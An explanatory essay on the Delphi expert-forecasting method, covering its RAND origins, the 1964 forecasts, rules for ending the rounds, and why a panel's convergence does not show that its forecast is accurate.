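# What convergence in Delphi expert forecasts shows about the accuracy of technology predictions

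## How a Delphi forecast is made

A Delphi study is a survey of experts in several anonymous rounds. The organisers put the same questions to every member of a panel and send round a summary of the answers. The panellists then answer again and may change their estimates. After a few rounds, the organisers report the median of the final answers as the panel's forecast.

Companies and public agencies adopted the method in the 1960s, largely to predict when future technologies would arrive. In most studies the estimates converge over successive rounds, and readers may take this agreement as a sign of a good forecast. In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969), one of the procedure's inventors, described the idea that a group in agreement is more likely to be correct as widespread but intuitive.

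### Why RAND devised it

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer ran the first Delphi study in the early 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that did much of its work for the United States Air Force. RAND published nothing about the study for some ten years. *Delphi Process* (Brown, 1968) reports that seven experts answered five questionnaires about a week apart. They had to choose the best set of industrial targets for an atomic attack and estimate how many bombs it would take to cut munitions output by a set amount. The largest estimate was about 100 times the smallest in the first round and about three times the smallest in the last. (heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs* gives the opening range as 50 to 5,000 bombs and the closing range as 167 to 360, a ratio closer to two to one.) The estimates converged even though the experts' target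 lists had only the steel industry in common, and nobody has ever been able to check whether the estimates were accurate.

In *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, Dalkey and Helmer (1963) gave the method's purpose as obtaining the "most reliable opinion consensus" of a group of experts. RAND's researchers distrusted face-to-face meetings, the obvious way to reach such a consensus. Dalkey's 1969 report lists three faults of these meetings. The person who talks most sways the result, though how much people talk has little to do with how much they know. Much of what people say serves their own or the group's interests and doesn't help solve the problem, which Dalkey calls noise. Members also feel pressure to conform.

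The procedure has one feature to address each fault. Panellists reply by questionnaire and never learn who gave which answer (anonymity), so a forceful talker cannot dominate. The organisers choose what information panellists share and send them a summary between rounds (controlled feedback), which keeps out the noise. They compute the group's answer from the individual ones, usually by taking the middle estimate (a statistical group answer), so every opinion counts towards the result and nobody has to agree to a common position.

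Because the group's answer is a statistic, a Delphi study can produce a forecast even if the experts still disagree at the end. In *Delphi*, Dalkey (1967) says that the method makes no particular attempt at unanimity and that a spread of opinions in the final round is the normal outcome. This is somewhat at odds with the word "consensus" in the 1963 statement of purpose, and the two aims have conflicted in Delphi work ever since.

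### The statistics of a panel

Suppose seven panellists date an event at 2028, 2030, 2031, 2035, 2040, 2055 and 2090. The median is the middle estimate, 2035. The lower and upper quartiles, here 2030 and 2055, cut off the lowest and highest quarters of the estimates. The interquartile range is the distance between them, 25 years, and covers the middle half of the panel. If the panellist at 2090 changes to "never", neither the median nor the quartiles move. This is convenient in technology forecasting, where somebody often does answer "never". But even when the interquartile range is narrow, up to a quarter of the estimates can lie far below it and up to a quarter far above it.

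The estimate is often a "50% year", the year by which a forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. For example, a forecaster who gives the event a 40% chance of happening by 1990 and a further 20% chance of happening during the 1990s has a 50% year of about 1995. The panel median is the median of the panelists' 50% years.

Brown illustrates a four-round study with the question of how large the world's population would be in 2000. In the first round, panellists each give a figure and rate their own competence on the question. The organisers send back the median and interquartile range, and in the second round panellists revise their figures if they wish and give their reasons. Those with low figures might cite the spread of birth control, while those with high figures might cite advances in medicine. In the third round, panellists see the new statistics and both sets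 of reasons, and say which arguments they find unconvincing and why. In the fourth round, they see these counter-arguments and give a final estimate. The median of the final estimates becomes the group's answer.

In other versions, the majority has less to do. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes inviting only the respondents outside the interquartile range to defend or reconsider their answers. These respondents can avoid writing a defence by moving their answers into the range.

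### The 1964 forecasts

Delphi became widely known through *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964), a year-long study of the world ten to fifty years ahead. Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire, including 35 RAND staff and 7 RAND consultants. Engineers and physical scientists were the largest groups, and the five writers included Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke. Six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population control, automation, space, the prevention of war and future weapons. Each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart, and on average 14.5 people per panel sent one back.

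In the first questionnaire, Gordon and Helmer asked the science panel to list inventions and discoveries that the world urgently needed and that looked feasible within fifty years. They condensed the replies to 49 items. In the second questionnaire, the panellists gave the probability that each item would come about in each of several periods. From each person's answers, Gordon and Helmer estimated the year by which that person gave the item a 50% chance of having come about. Because the first questionnaire had no questions about dates, the first-round forecast, meaning the estimates people gave before any feedback, comes from the second.

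Gordon and Helmer judged that the panel already agreed reasonably well on 10 of the 49 items. One was reliable weather forecasts, with a median date of 1975 and quartiles of 1972 and 1988. They told the panel about this consensus and asked anyone who strongly disagreed to say so. They kept 17 of the other 39 items because those seemed worth pursuing, and dropped the rest.

Two of the 17 items, chemical control over heredity and the popular use of drugs to control personality, show how the estimates moved. In the third questionnaire, Gordon and Helmer reported that the panel agreed control of heredity would happen but not when, and that opinions on the drugs diverged, possibly because people had understood the question differently. Panellists now stated their 50% year directly, and anyone whose year fell outside a stated period had to explain briefly why. The fourth questionnaire gave the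 majority view on both items as "by 2000" and included the dissenters' reasons. Dissenters on heredity thought control would take longer or never come because it meant intervening in the embryo, which required a way of growing embryos outside the womb. Dissenters on the drugs thought that research had barely begun and that public hostility would cause delays.

| Questionnaire | Replies from the science panel | Heredity: median | Heredity: quartiles | Personality drugs: median | Personality drugs: quartiles |
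|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 11 | 1993 | 1982–2033 | 2050 | 1984–2050 |
| Third | 18 | 2000 | 1989–2015 | 2000 | 1980–2033 |
| Fourth | 23 | 2000 | 1990–2010 | 1983 | 1980–2000 |

The interquartile range fell from 51 years to 26 and then 20 for heredity, and from 66 to 53 and then 20 for the drugs. Gordon and Helmer considered both final results a reasonably narrow consensus. They had no formal rule for when to stop, of the kind later studies adopted. If they had stopped one questionnaire earlier, the panel's forecast for the drugs would have been 2000 instead of 1983.

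Across all the repeated questions in the science, automation, space and weapons panels, the final interquartile range was typically about five-eighths of the original. This figure leaves out the questions the experimenters dropped, including some on which the first answers lay far apart. They say they cannot guess whether opinions on those would have converged. The panel also stayed divided on some of the repeated questions. For example, the final quartiles for manufacturing rocket propellant on the Moon were 1980 and 2020.

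### What else changed between the rounds

The panellists in the last row of the table were mostly different people from those in the first, and they answered a different question, so the table does not show experts persuading one another.

The wording of the items changed between questionnaires. By the fourth, "chemical control over heredity" had become the feasibility, though not necessarily the acceptance, of chemical control over some hereditary defects by modifying genes, which is narrower and easier to picture. The drugs item became the widespread and socially accepted use of nonnarcotic drugs, excluding alcohol, to produce specific changes in personality. Two people who had interpreted the original drugs item differently could now give closer forecasts without learning anything about pharmacology.

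In their automation panel, Gordon and Helmer replaced an item about machines as a significant source of intelligence with one about a machine that could understand standard IQ tests and score above 150. Before the last questionnaire, they added a note that "understand" meant only being able to respond to printed questions. The upper quartile of the forecasts began at "never", moved to 2025 and finished at 2000.

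In the second questionnaire, panellists chose from a list of periods, the last of which ended in 2013, or answered "later" or "never". A quartile of 2033 or 2050 from that round must depend partly on how the experimenters turned "later than 2013" into a year. From the third questionnaire on, panellists wrote the year themselves.

The panel's membership also changed between rounds. Only 11 people returned the second questionnaire and 23 returned the fourth, so at least 12 of the people whose answers produced the final quartiles had given no first-round forecast. According to the report's appendix, 47% of the science panel, including volunteers from other panels, answered only one questionnaire and 8% answered all four. These percentages and the total of 67 replies fit a panel of 36 people, three of whom answered all four. Gordon and Helmer thought that so many substitutions hindered convergence,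 which is plausible because newcomers bring new disagreement. But with samples this small, a change of membership can shift a quartile by decades in either direction.

The world also changed between rounds. In June 1963 and again in January 1964, the war panel estimated the probability of a major war within ten years. No one who answered both times raised their estimate, which Gordon and Helmer took as some support for the idea that events in between had made people more optimistic.

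Gordon and Helmer only conjectured that sharper wording had helped to narrow the ranges for the two items in the table, and they were even less sure what had moved the medians. Feedback may well have contributed, but it can act in more than one way. Dalkey (1967) named three influences clearly present in a Delphi exercise: social pressure, rethinking the problem, and information passing between panellists. He could not yet say how much of the convergence each produced. Gordon and Helmer conceded that anonymous feedback still exerts mild social pressure, and they listed the comparison of pressure with persuasive reasoning as a topic for further research. On the drugs item, the panel had read that the majority expected the change "by 2000", and three-quarters of the final replies then fell in 2000 or earlier. Conformity would produce that pattern, but so would the clearer definition or a dozen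 new respondents who happened to be optimists.

### Convergence, agreement, stability and accuracy

Convergence is a fall in the spread of forecasts from one round to the next, as when the range for heredity narrowed from 51 years to 20. Agreement is a small spread at a given moment. The panel already agreed on the weather-forecast item the first time it was asked, when the quartiles were 16 years apart. A panel can also converge without agreeing. The range for personality drugs shrank by 13 years between the second and third questionnaires, but the middle half of the forecasts still spanned more than 50 years.

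Stability means that the answers have nearly stopped changing between rounds. If half a panel says 2030, the other half says 2060, and nobody changes their answer in the next round, the answers are stable even though the panel is split.

Accuracy is how close a forecast comes to the actual event. If a panel's median forecast is 2000 and the event happens in 2012, the panel's error is 12 years, whether the quartiles were 5 or 50 years apart. Organisers can calculate convergence, agreement and stability from the questionnaires alone, but to measure accuracy they have to wait for the event or ask questions whose answers they already know. Dalkey did the latter in the experiments behind his 1969 report, with questions such as how many telephones there were in Africa in 1965. He reported convergence and accuracy as separate results, and remarked that convergence would be less than desirable if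 it moved a group away from the correct answer.

The interquartile range measures how much the experts differ from one another, but not how uncertain each expert is. Gordon and Helmer also asked several panels for the year by which they felt 90% confident that an event would have happened. This was typically about 1.8 times as far in the future as the 50% year. If a 1964 panel gave 2000 as the 50% year, the 90% year would be roughly 2029. Every member could have agreed on 2000 and still seen a one-in-ten chance that the event would happen after 2029.

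The 1964 report dated control of heredity to 2000, with quartiles of 1990 and 2010. A few months earlier, the quartiles had been 1982 and 2033. What can anyone infer about the future from this narrowing?

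## Rules for stopping the rounds, and what they test

Gordon and Helmer had no formal rule for ending their 1964 study, but later organisers often write one into their plans. Under a fixed-spread rule, they end the rounds once the spread of the answers is at or below a set value. Under a stability rule, they end the rounds once the answers have nearly stopped changing, whether or not the panellists agree. Some organisers decide beforehand how many rounds to hold.

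Von der Gracht (2012), in *Consensus measurement in Delphi studies*, reviewed the consensus criteria used since the 1960s. He considered measuring consensus important for interpreting a Delphi study, although consensus is not the aim of the technique. Many researchers do treat it as the aim. Diamond and colleagues (2014), in *Defining consensus*, found that about 98 of 100 randomly sampled Delphi studies from 2000 to 2009 claimed to assess consensus.

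### Rules that measure agreement

One kind of fixed-spread rule uses the interquartile range. Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer (1975), in *Experiments in Delphi Methodology*, gave the example of a range no larger than two units on a ten-unit scale. For a forecast of a date, the organisers choose a number of years, w, and stop when

upper quartile − lower quartile ≤ w

Passing the test shows that the middle half of the answers lie within w years of one another. It doesn't show that the spread has fallen, because a panel that agreed from the start would pass in the first round.

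A second kind uses the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the answers (roughly, their typical distance from the mean) divided by the mean. The organisers stop when

standard deviation ÷ mean ≤ c

*Omnichannel Strategy and Consumer Behavior in Distribution Channels*, a Delphi study of the eye-care trade, counted any coefficient from 0 to 0.5 as consensus and stopped after the third round. *Protocol for developing an evidence-based expert consensus on efficacy evaluation*, a plan for a panel on childhood tic disorders, set the limit at 0.25. A panel with a coefficient of 0.4 would therefore meet the first standard but not the second.

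A panel passes a test based on the coefficient of variation when the standard deviation of its answers is small relative to their mean. This makes sense for costs or tonnages, which have a true zero, but not for calendar years. Suppose a panel surveyed in 2026 gives a mean date of 2036 with a standard deviation of 10 years. If the organisers divide by the calendar year, the coefficient is 10/2036, or about 0.005, and the panel passes easily. If they divide by the number of years ahead, it is 10/10, or 1, and the panel fails. If even one expert answers "never", the panel has no mean date, so the coefficient can't be calculated.

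Organisers can instead require a minimum percentage of the answers to fall within a band, for example 75% of the panel within five years of the median. Passing then shows that at least that percentage gave similar answers, where the width of the band defines "similar". The choice of band can decide whether a panel passes. *An exploration of the use of simple statistics to measure consensus* (2007) describes a study that put statements about teamwork between health professions to 12 students over three rounds. For one statement, the share who chose "agree" was 55%, then 100%, then 67%. Under a rule that 75% must choose the same answer, the panel would pass only in the second round. If "agree" and "strongly agree" counted together, it would pass in all three, with 82%, 100% and 92%.

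### Rules that count rounds or measure change

The simplest rule is to stop after a set number of rounds, which doesn't test the answers. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, wrote that the standard procedure is to continue until the answers show some stability, but that organisers seldom repeat the questionnaire more than once or twice.

Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer proposed a way to measure stability. They had run a Delphi study in which 21 people in a class of transport planners rated the importance of planning goals on a nine-point scale. For each point on the scale, they counted how many people chose it in one round and in the next, and took the difference, ignoring its sign. They added up these differences and halved the total, because a person who moves lowers one count and raises another. Then they divided by the number of panellists:

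change = (sum of the differences ÷ 2) ÷ number of panellists

For one goal, the differences between the first and second rounds added up to 12, which means six net changes among 21 people, or 28.6%. Between the second and third rounds, they added up to 4, which means two net changes, or 9.5%.

Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer treated a change of less than 15% as stable. They said they had no statistical theory behind this figure. They had noticed that about 15% of the people who had given the most popular rating moved off it between rounds, and they took that much movement to be background noise. With 21 people, the rule allows at most three net changes. By the third round, eight of the nine goals had passed, three of them at 14%, so one more net change would have made any of those three fail. For the remaining goal, the change had grown from 24% to 33%.

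The measure leaves out changes that cancel. If one panellist moves from 2030 to 2060 and another moves from 2060 to 2030, the result is zero. It also ignores the size of a move, so moving one point along the scale counts the same as moving eight. Scheibe and his colleagues accepted this because they were interested in the group's opinion rather than individuals' opinions. The researchers who surveyed the 12 students used kappa, which measures how closely each person's answers match between rounds, beyond what chance would produce. In *An exploration of the use of simple statistics to measure consensus*, kappa was lower between the second and third rounds than between the first and second for three of the eight statements, meaning that people's answers to those three became less consistent as the study went on.

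Other organisers use significance tests. Kalaian and Kasim (2012), in *Terminating Sequential Delphi Survey Data Collection*, surveyed such tests and argued that organisers need them to make a sound decision to stop. *Identification of threshold concepts in the undergraduate orthodontics curriculum* required 80% agreement and, after the first round, a McNemar test (which compares the same people's yes-or-no answers at two times) that showed no significant change. The test is a weak requirement for a small panel. If five members of a panel of 15 switch from "no" to "yes" and none switch the other way, the exact form of the test gives a p-value of about 0.06, so the answers count as stable even though a third of the panel changed their minds.

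Shah and Kalaian describe a similar rule, under which organisers drop a question from later rounds if an F-test finds no significant difference between the variances of the answers in two rounds. They relay the warning that Delphi data may seriously violate the test's assumptions, including that the two sets of answers are independent. Small panels meet this rule easily too, because with 15 answers in each round, one variance must be about three times the other before the usual 5% test detects a difference.

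Passing a stability rule shows, at best, that another round of the same kind would probably change the answers little. The answers may be stable because the panellists are satisfied with them, or because they have stopped thinking about the question.

### How studies stop in practice

Schifano and Niederberger (2025), in *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, examined 287 studies that aimed at consensus and were published in English or German between January 2018 and April 2021. The studies covered clinical care, health services, medical education and research methods, so they are only an indirect guide to practice in technology forecasting. The sample also leans towards well-reported work. Of the 490 papers left after a first screening, Schifano and Niederberger excluded 194 because it was unclear whether the researchers had run a proper Delphi study or how they had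 defined consensus.

| Reason for stopping | Studies | Share of 287 |
|---|---|---|
| Preset number of rounds | 85 | 30% |
| Agreement reached | 66 | 23% |
| Stable answers | 26 | 9% |
| Other | 4 | 1% |
| Unclear or not reported | 132 | 46% |

Only 155 of the 287 studies gave a reason for stopping. Of these, 55% stopped after a preset number of rounds, 43% on reaching agreement and 17% on finding stable answers. These percentages add up to more than 100% because some studies gave more than one reason. Three rounds were the most common number (54% of all studies), followed by two (36%).

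*Use of Delphi in health sciences research*, a narrative review, claims that over 70% of Delphi studies run for a preset number of rounds rather than stopping on consensus. Schifano and Niederberger's count is consistent with the claim that most studies don't stop on consensus, since 77% of the studies didn't give agreement as a reason for stopping. But the count doesn't show that the number of rounds was preset, because about 60% of those studies gave no clear reason for stopping.

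Even researchers who report their rules in detail often confuse agreement with stability. In *Development of a Core Set of Nursing-Sensitive Patient Outcomes*, the researchers stopped after two rounds because the medians hadn't moved and the interquartile ranges were stable or smaller, and they took this to mean that the experts' judgement had converged. But interquartile ranges that stayed the same would meet this condition without any convergence. In *Development and consensus-based validation of a comprehensive population survey instrument*, a Delphi study to develop a survey on municipal crisis preparedness, the researchers took an interquartile range of 1 or less as a sign of "opinion stability". That range measures agreement within a single round, whereas measuring stability requires comparing two rounds.

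### The same threshold on different questions

A panel might answer two questions in 2026 under a rule that the interquartile range must be no more than five years. Its median forecast is 2029 for the first event, with quartiles of 2028 and 2033, and 2076 for the second, with quartiles of 2074 and 2079. Both forecasts pass. But the range for the first event is longer than the expected three-year wait, and somebody planning for 2028 would act quite differently from somebody planning for 2033. A five-year range is remarkably narrow for an event expected in fifty years.

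The 1964 forecasts have the same problem. The panel expected reliable weather forecasts in 11 years, with a range of 16 years, and control of heredity in 36 years, with a final range of 20 years. Both ranges would meet a 20-year limit, although the weather range was more than twice as wide relative to the time ahead.

Organisers can divide the interquartile range by the number of years from the survey to the median date. This makes near and distant events easier to compare, but it gives panels another way to meet the stopping rule, by moving their forecasts later. If the median is 10 years ahead and the range is 10 years, the ratio is 1. If every panellist then adds 10 years to their forecast, the ratio falls to 0.5, although the range is still 10 years.

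The choice of rating scale can also affect whether a panel reaches consensus. Schifano and Niederberger describe an experiment by Lange and colleagues, who applied a 75% cut-off to scales of three, five and nine points. The five-point scale gave the least consensus and the nine-point scale the most, partly because the number of points that counted as agreement differed between scales. Researchers also use different cut-offs, ranging from 50% to 90% in emergency nursing alone, according to *Applying real-time Delphi methods*.

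### How a panel of 15 can pass

Suppose that 15 engineers forecast in 2026 when commercial fusion power will arrive. Their first-round forecasts are 2028, 2029, 2031, 2031, 2033, 2034, 2034, 2036, 2038, 2038, 2043, 2047, 2055, 2065 and 2080. The organisers will stop when the interquartile range is ten years or less. The table shows three ways the panel could meet this rule in the next round. Each quartile is the middle value of the lower or upper half of the answers.

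| What happens | Answers | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Interquartile range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 15 | 2031 | 2036 | 2047 | 16 years |
| The three latest forecasters drop out | 12 | 2031 | 2034 | 2038 | 7 years |
| The organisers reword the question | 15 | 2031 | 2036 | 2039 | 8 years |
| Two panellists move to 2040 | 15 | 2031 | 2036 | 2040 | 9 years |

When the three people with the latest forecasts drop out, the range falls by more than half, although nobody has changed a forecast. If the three with the earliest forecasts had dropped out instead, the range would have risen to 17 years. Losing three people out of 15 is not unusual. In the studies that Schifano and Niederberger reviewed, panels that didn't grow were on average 19% smaller in the last round than in the first. Schifano and Niederberger quote Gargon and colleagues, who suspect that the people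 who leave are those with minority opinions, which would make consensus look stronger than it is. They add that the reasons for dropping out usually remain unknown.

In the version with rewording, the three forecasters who gave the latest dates had taken "commercial" in the original item to mean profitable without subsidy. The organisers change the item to "a fusion plant sells electricity to a grid", and the three now answer 2037, 2039 and 2040. As with the reworded items of 1964, the two ranges come from different questions, so the difference between them doesn't measure convergence. Rewording between rounds is routine. In *Developing a core competency framework for psychiatric pharmacists*, for example, the researchers revised any item with 60–79% agreement or an interquartile range above 1 before asking about it again.

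In the last row, the panellists who had forecast 2043 and 2047 both change their answers to 2040. The other 13 forecasts, including 2055, 2065 and 2080, stay the same. The panel still passes, because in a panel of 15 each quartile depends on one person's answer.

For the same reason, the measured range depends heavily on who is on the panel. If the forecasts of all suitable experts followed a bell curve with an interquartile range of 15 years, the range in a random panel of 15 would typically be off by four or five years, and in a panel of 60 by a little over two. *Sample size in multistakeholder Delphi surveys* (2024) reports that panels of 20 to 30 people, resampled from real surveys, reproduced the surveys' results 64% to 77% of the time. It took 60 to 80 people to reach at least 80%.

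The mix of experts can matter more than their number. *A Delphi Evaluation of Agreement between Organizations* (Jones, 1975) reports separate Delphi studies with four US Air Force organisations, in which 61 experts ranked 30 possible future systems. Jones considered the system planners best qualified to judge how important each system would be to national defence, but they converged less on that question than the staff of the three laboratories did. He pointed out that the less expert majority in a single combined panel might have produced a "false sense of expert agreement".

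Ending the study at the first round that passes makes all these effects worse, because organisers never see whether the agreement would have lasted. The 12 students were unanimous in the second round, but only 67% gave the same answer a round later. The researchers' average ranks for this statement fit 12 replies in the first and third rounds but only ten in the second, so absences may have helped produce the unanimity. Suppose a panel's opinions aren't really changing, but random shifts bring its interquartile range under the limit in one round out of five. If the rounds were independent, the chance of passing at least once in four rounds would be 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. Real panellists remember their earlier answers, so the true chance would be lower, but it would still grow with every extra round.

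### The case for setting a rule in advance

Even with these weaknesses, a stopping rule is better than none. The OTexts textbook on forecasting advises repeating the rounds until the variability of the answers has fallen to a "satisfactory level". Organisers who haven't set a number for that level can stop whenever they like the result. In the 1964 study, anyone free to choose the last round after seeing the answers could have dated personality drugs to 2050, 2000 or 1983. *An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors* compares a preset stopping rule to fixing hypotheses and acceptable error rates before an experiment, which keeps researchers from making arbitrary decisions along the way.

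A stopping rule also limits how much of the experts' time a study takes. Boulkedid and colleagues (2011), in *Using and Reporting the Delphi Method for Selecting Healthcare Quality Indicators*, warned that stopping too soon may give invalid results, while many rounds tire the panel and cause steep dropout. According to *Use of Delphi in health sciences research*, frustrated panellists may also eventually agree with each other just to end the study.

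Good rules can deal with several of the problems in the fusion example. Veugelers, Gaakeer and colleagues (2020), in *Improving design choices in Delphi studies in medicine*, asked 20 emergency physicians to set minimum standards for emergency departments in the Netherlands. Consensus meant 70% agreement, but any two panellists who gave similar reasons could reopen an item that had passed. If two panellists suggested the same change of wording, the reworded item went back to the whole panel, even if the old version had reached 70%. If an item had no consensus after four rounds, with no major shifts and no suggested changes, the researchers accepted the disagreement as the result. They also put a lot of effort into reminders and phone calls, and all 20 physicians answered every round. The drawback was that the study took eight rounds and a final confirmation round.

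A stopping rule can only keep organisers from stopping whenever they like if they set it before they see the answers. Of the 287 studies in Schifano and Niederberger's review, 36% reported defining consensus in advance and 3% afterwards, while the other 61% didn't say. To check stability, organisers must keep asking about items that have already met the consensus rule. Many drop these items to shorten the questionnaire. Schifano and Niederberger point out that nobody can then tell whether the agreement would have held.

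### From a narrow range to an accurate forecast

Readers who take a panel's convergence as a sign of a good forecast are relying on an argument with three premises:

1. The spread of the forecasts fell below the threshold.
2. It fell because the panellists exchanged relevant information.
3. That information reduced the panel error.

From these they conclude that the forecast is probably accurate.

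A fixed-spread rule checks only whether the spread is below the threshold. To show that the spread fell, the organisers also need a first-round forecast from the same people on the same question. A stability rule doesn't check any of the three premises, since a divided panel can be stable. Stopping after a fixed number of rounds doesn't check them either.

Passing the rule is also weak evidence that the panellists exchanged relevant information. In *Experiments in Group Prediction* (1968), Dalkey reported that in most cases a wide first-round spread kept shrinking from round to round. Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer likewise described a strong natural tendency for opinion in a Delphi study to move towards the centre. If the spread nearly always falls, a fall is little evidence that a particular panel learned anything. The municipal-preparedness survey used Kendall's W, a statistic that measures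 how similarly panellists rank a set of items, to try to separate real stabilisation from social compliance. But W rises both when panellists persuade one another and when they give way to the majority, so it can't be used to distinguish the two.

The claim that information reduces error needs separate evidence. *The Performance of Forecasting Groups in Computer Dialogue and Face-to-Face Discussion* (Brockhoff, 1975) states that a reduction in variance is not in itself a criterion of better performance. Brockhoff therefore tested the fall in variance and the improvement in performance as separate hypotheses in his experiments with bank employees. Relevant information can also mislead panellists, for instance if they learn about a promising prototype but not the cost of manufacturing it.

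Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. If exchanging good information cuts the panel's error from 40 years to 30, the forecast has improved but is still off by 30 years. Calling it accurate would require knowing how far the whole panel was from the true date to begin with, which the spread of its answers doesn't measure.

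## Why a panel can agree and still be wrong

A short equation links the spread of a panel's estimates to the error of their mean. It shows how the estimates can converge, and even become more accurate on average, while the panel's forecast stays just as wrong.

### The error of the mean

Call the true value T, the mean of the estimates m, and one panellist's estimate x. The panellist's error is the gap between the estimate and the mean plus the gap between the mean and the truth:

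x − T = (x − m) + (m − T)

Squaring both sides gives

(x − T)² = (x − m)² + 2(x − m)(m − T) + (m − T)²

Now take the average over the whole panel. The gaps between the estimates and their mean add up to zero, so the middle term disappears. The average of (x − m)² is the variance of the estimates, which is the square of their standard deviation. The last term is the same for everybody. Rearranging gives

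squared error of the mean = average squared individual error − variance of the estimates

Krogh and Vedelsby used this identity to study groups of neural networks in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* (1994), but it holds for any set of numerical estimates. Scott Page of the University of Michigan calls it the Diversity Prediction Theorem. It also works for probabilities, and *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) applies it to the averaged forecasts of AI models on yes-or-no questions.

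Because a squared error can't be negative, the average squared individual error must be at least as large as the variance of the forecasts. A wide spread therefore means that the panellists are, on average, far from the truth, wherever it lies, but as Krogh and Vedelsby put it, low disagreement "does not necessarily imply a low error".

### Five experts and a five-year rule

In an invented example, five experts predict that an AI milestone will arrive in 2030, 2035, 2040, 2045 and 2060, respectively. It arrives in 2036. After the first round, the organisers show everyone the mean, 2042, and each expert moves their estimate halfway towards it. With five estimates, the second and fourth can serve as the quartiles.

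| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates | 2030, 2035, 2040, 2045, 2060 | 2036, 2038.5, 2041, 2043.5, 2051 |
| Mean | 2042 | 2042 |
| Quartiles | 2035 and 2045 | 2038.5 and 2043.5 |
| Interquartile range | 10 years | 5 years |
| Average squared individual error | 142 | 62.5 |
| Variance of the estimates | 106 | 26.5 |
| Squared error of the mean | 36 | 36 |

In the first round, the average squared error of the individual forecasts is 142 and their variance is 106. The difference, 36, is the squared error of the mean, so the mean is off by six years. In the second round, the average squared error and the variance both fall by 79.5, to 62.5 and 26.5, so the difference is still 36 and the mean is still off by six years.

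Organisers who had set a limit of five years for the interquartile range would now stop, whatever the true year was, because their calculation doesn't depend on it. The mean would have been exactly right if the milestone had arrived in 2042, but 28 years early if it had arrived in 2070. The range has also become misleading. The year 2036 fell between the quartiles in the first round but not in the second, so a reader of the final results would think it less likely than a reader of the first round would.

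Three of the five experts got closer to the truth and two moved away from it. The expert who had said 2035 was the most accurate at the start, but that expert's error grew from one year to two and a half.

Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, state that the change in average squared individual error equals the change in the group's squared error plus the change in variance. When variance falls, individuals therefore gain more, or lose less, than the group does. If the five experts had all agreed on 2047, the panel's error would have grown from 6 years to 11, but the average squared individual error would have fallen from 142 to 121. Variance fell in 90% of the 2,236 trials that Pilgrim and Becker reanalysed from six published papers, in which people made estimates before and after communicating. An experimenter who scores individual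 panellists will therefore usually get a more favourable result for feedback than one who scores the panel's forecast.

The identity doesn't show that disagreement is valuable in itself. If a sixth expert joined the first round and said 2100, the variance would rise from 106 to about 556, but the average squared individual error would rise more, from 142 to 801. The mean would then be nearly 16 years off. *Collective Error = Average Individual Error*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also rejects the identity as a reason to defer to the average opinion.

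### Movement towards the centre

In 1974, the statistician Morris DeGroot published a model of how a group reaches consensus. In each period, everyone replaces their estimate with a weighted average of their own and other people's. According to *Opinion Exchange Dynamics* (2014), a survey of such models, DeGroot's contribution was to apply standard results about Markov processes (random processes whose next step depends only on the present state) to a social setting.

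If the weights stay fixed and everyone influences everyone else, directly or through others, the estimates converge on a single weighted average of the initial ones, except in special cases where opinions cycle forever. A person's weight in this average depends on how much others listen to them, and *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics* (2025) adds that being listened to by influential people counts for more. Whether the group converges does not depend on the true value, and because everyone ends up with the same estimate, they are either all right or all wrong.

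A Delphi panel can be a simple case of this model. Everyone sees the same central value c and moves a fraction w of the way towards it:

new estimate = x + w(c − x)

If two panellists start at x and y, the difference between their forecasts after one revision is (1 − w)(x − y). The standard deviation and the interquartile range therefore also shrink to 1 − w times their previous values. After k revisions, they are (1 − w)ᵏ times their original values.

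If everyone moves the same fraction of the way to the centre at each revision, we can predict when a fixed-spread rule will end a study. With a starting range of 20 years, a limit of 5 years and moves of 30%, the range shrinks to 14, 9.8, 6.9 and then 4.8 years, so the panel passes after four revisions. If everyone moves halfway, it passes after two. In the 1964 study, the final range was typically about five-eighths of the original. Two revisions in which everyone moved a fifth of the way would have produced nearly the same reduction (0.8² = 0.64), but the wording and membership also changed, so the real cause was probably more complicated.

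Movement of this kind can be sensible. Pilgrim and Becker work out how much weight a person should give their own estimate when the person's errors are independent of the group's and neither leans systematically early or late:

best weight on own estimate = group's error variance ÷ (own error variance + group's error variance)

If a panellist is typically off by eight years and the average of the others by four, the best weight for the panellist's own estimate is 16 ÷ (64 + 16), or 0.2, so the panellist should move 80% of the way towards the others' average. If the errors are reversed, the panellist should move only 20% of the way. Even the best expert should move a little. A panellist who treats the others' estimates as evidence may therefore give the same answers as one who dislikes standing out, and the organisers can't distinguish between them using the estimates alone.

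### Why the median should stay where it is

Most Delphi studies report the median, but *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) points out that, for squared error, the identity holds only when estimates are combined by taking the mean. The median can even have a larger squared error than the panellists have on average. Suppose three experts say 2030, two say 2050, and the event happens in 2050. The median, 2030, has a squared error of 400, while the average squared individual error is 240. The mean, 2038, has a squared error of 144. *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) explains that the mean also has a smaller error than the average individual under many other measures of error, essentially any that is strictly convex, meaning that each extra year of error adds more to the penalty than the one before.

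Suppose a Delphi panel has an odd number of members. If the organisers show them the median and each member moves part of the way towards it, the median stays the same, even if the members move by different fractions.

The proof depends only on the order of the estimates. In a panel of 15, the median is the eighth estimate, and the panellist who gave it doesn't move because they are already at the median. The seven panellists at or below it may move up and the seven at or above it may move down, but none of them passes it. There are still seven estimates on each side, so the median doesn't change. The same argument works for any odd number of panellists.

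In a panel with an even number of experts, the median is halfway between the two middle estimates. If one of these moves further towards the median than the other, the median shifts, but by at most a quarter of the original gap between them. For example, if the middle estimates are 2034 and 2044, the median is 2039, and it stays between 2036.5 and 2041.5 when the experts move towards it.

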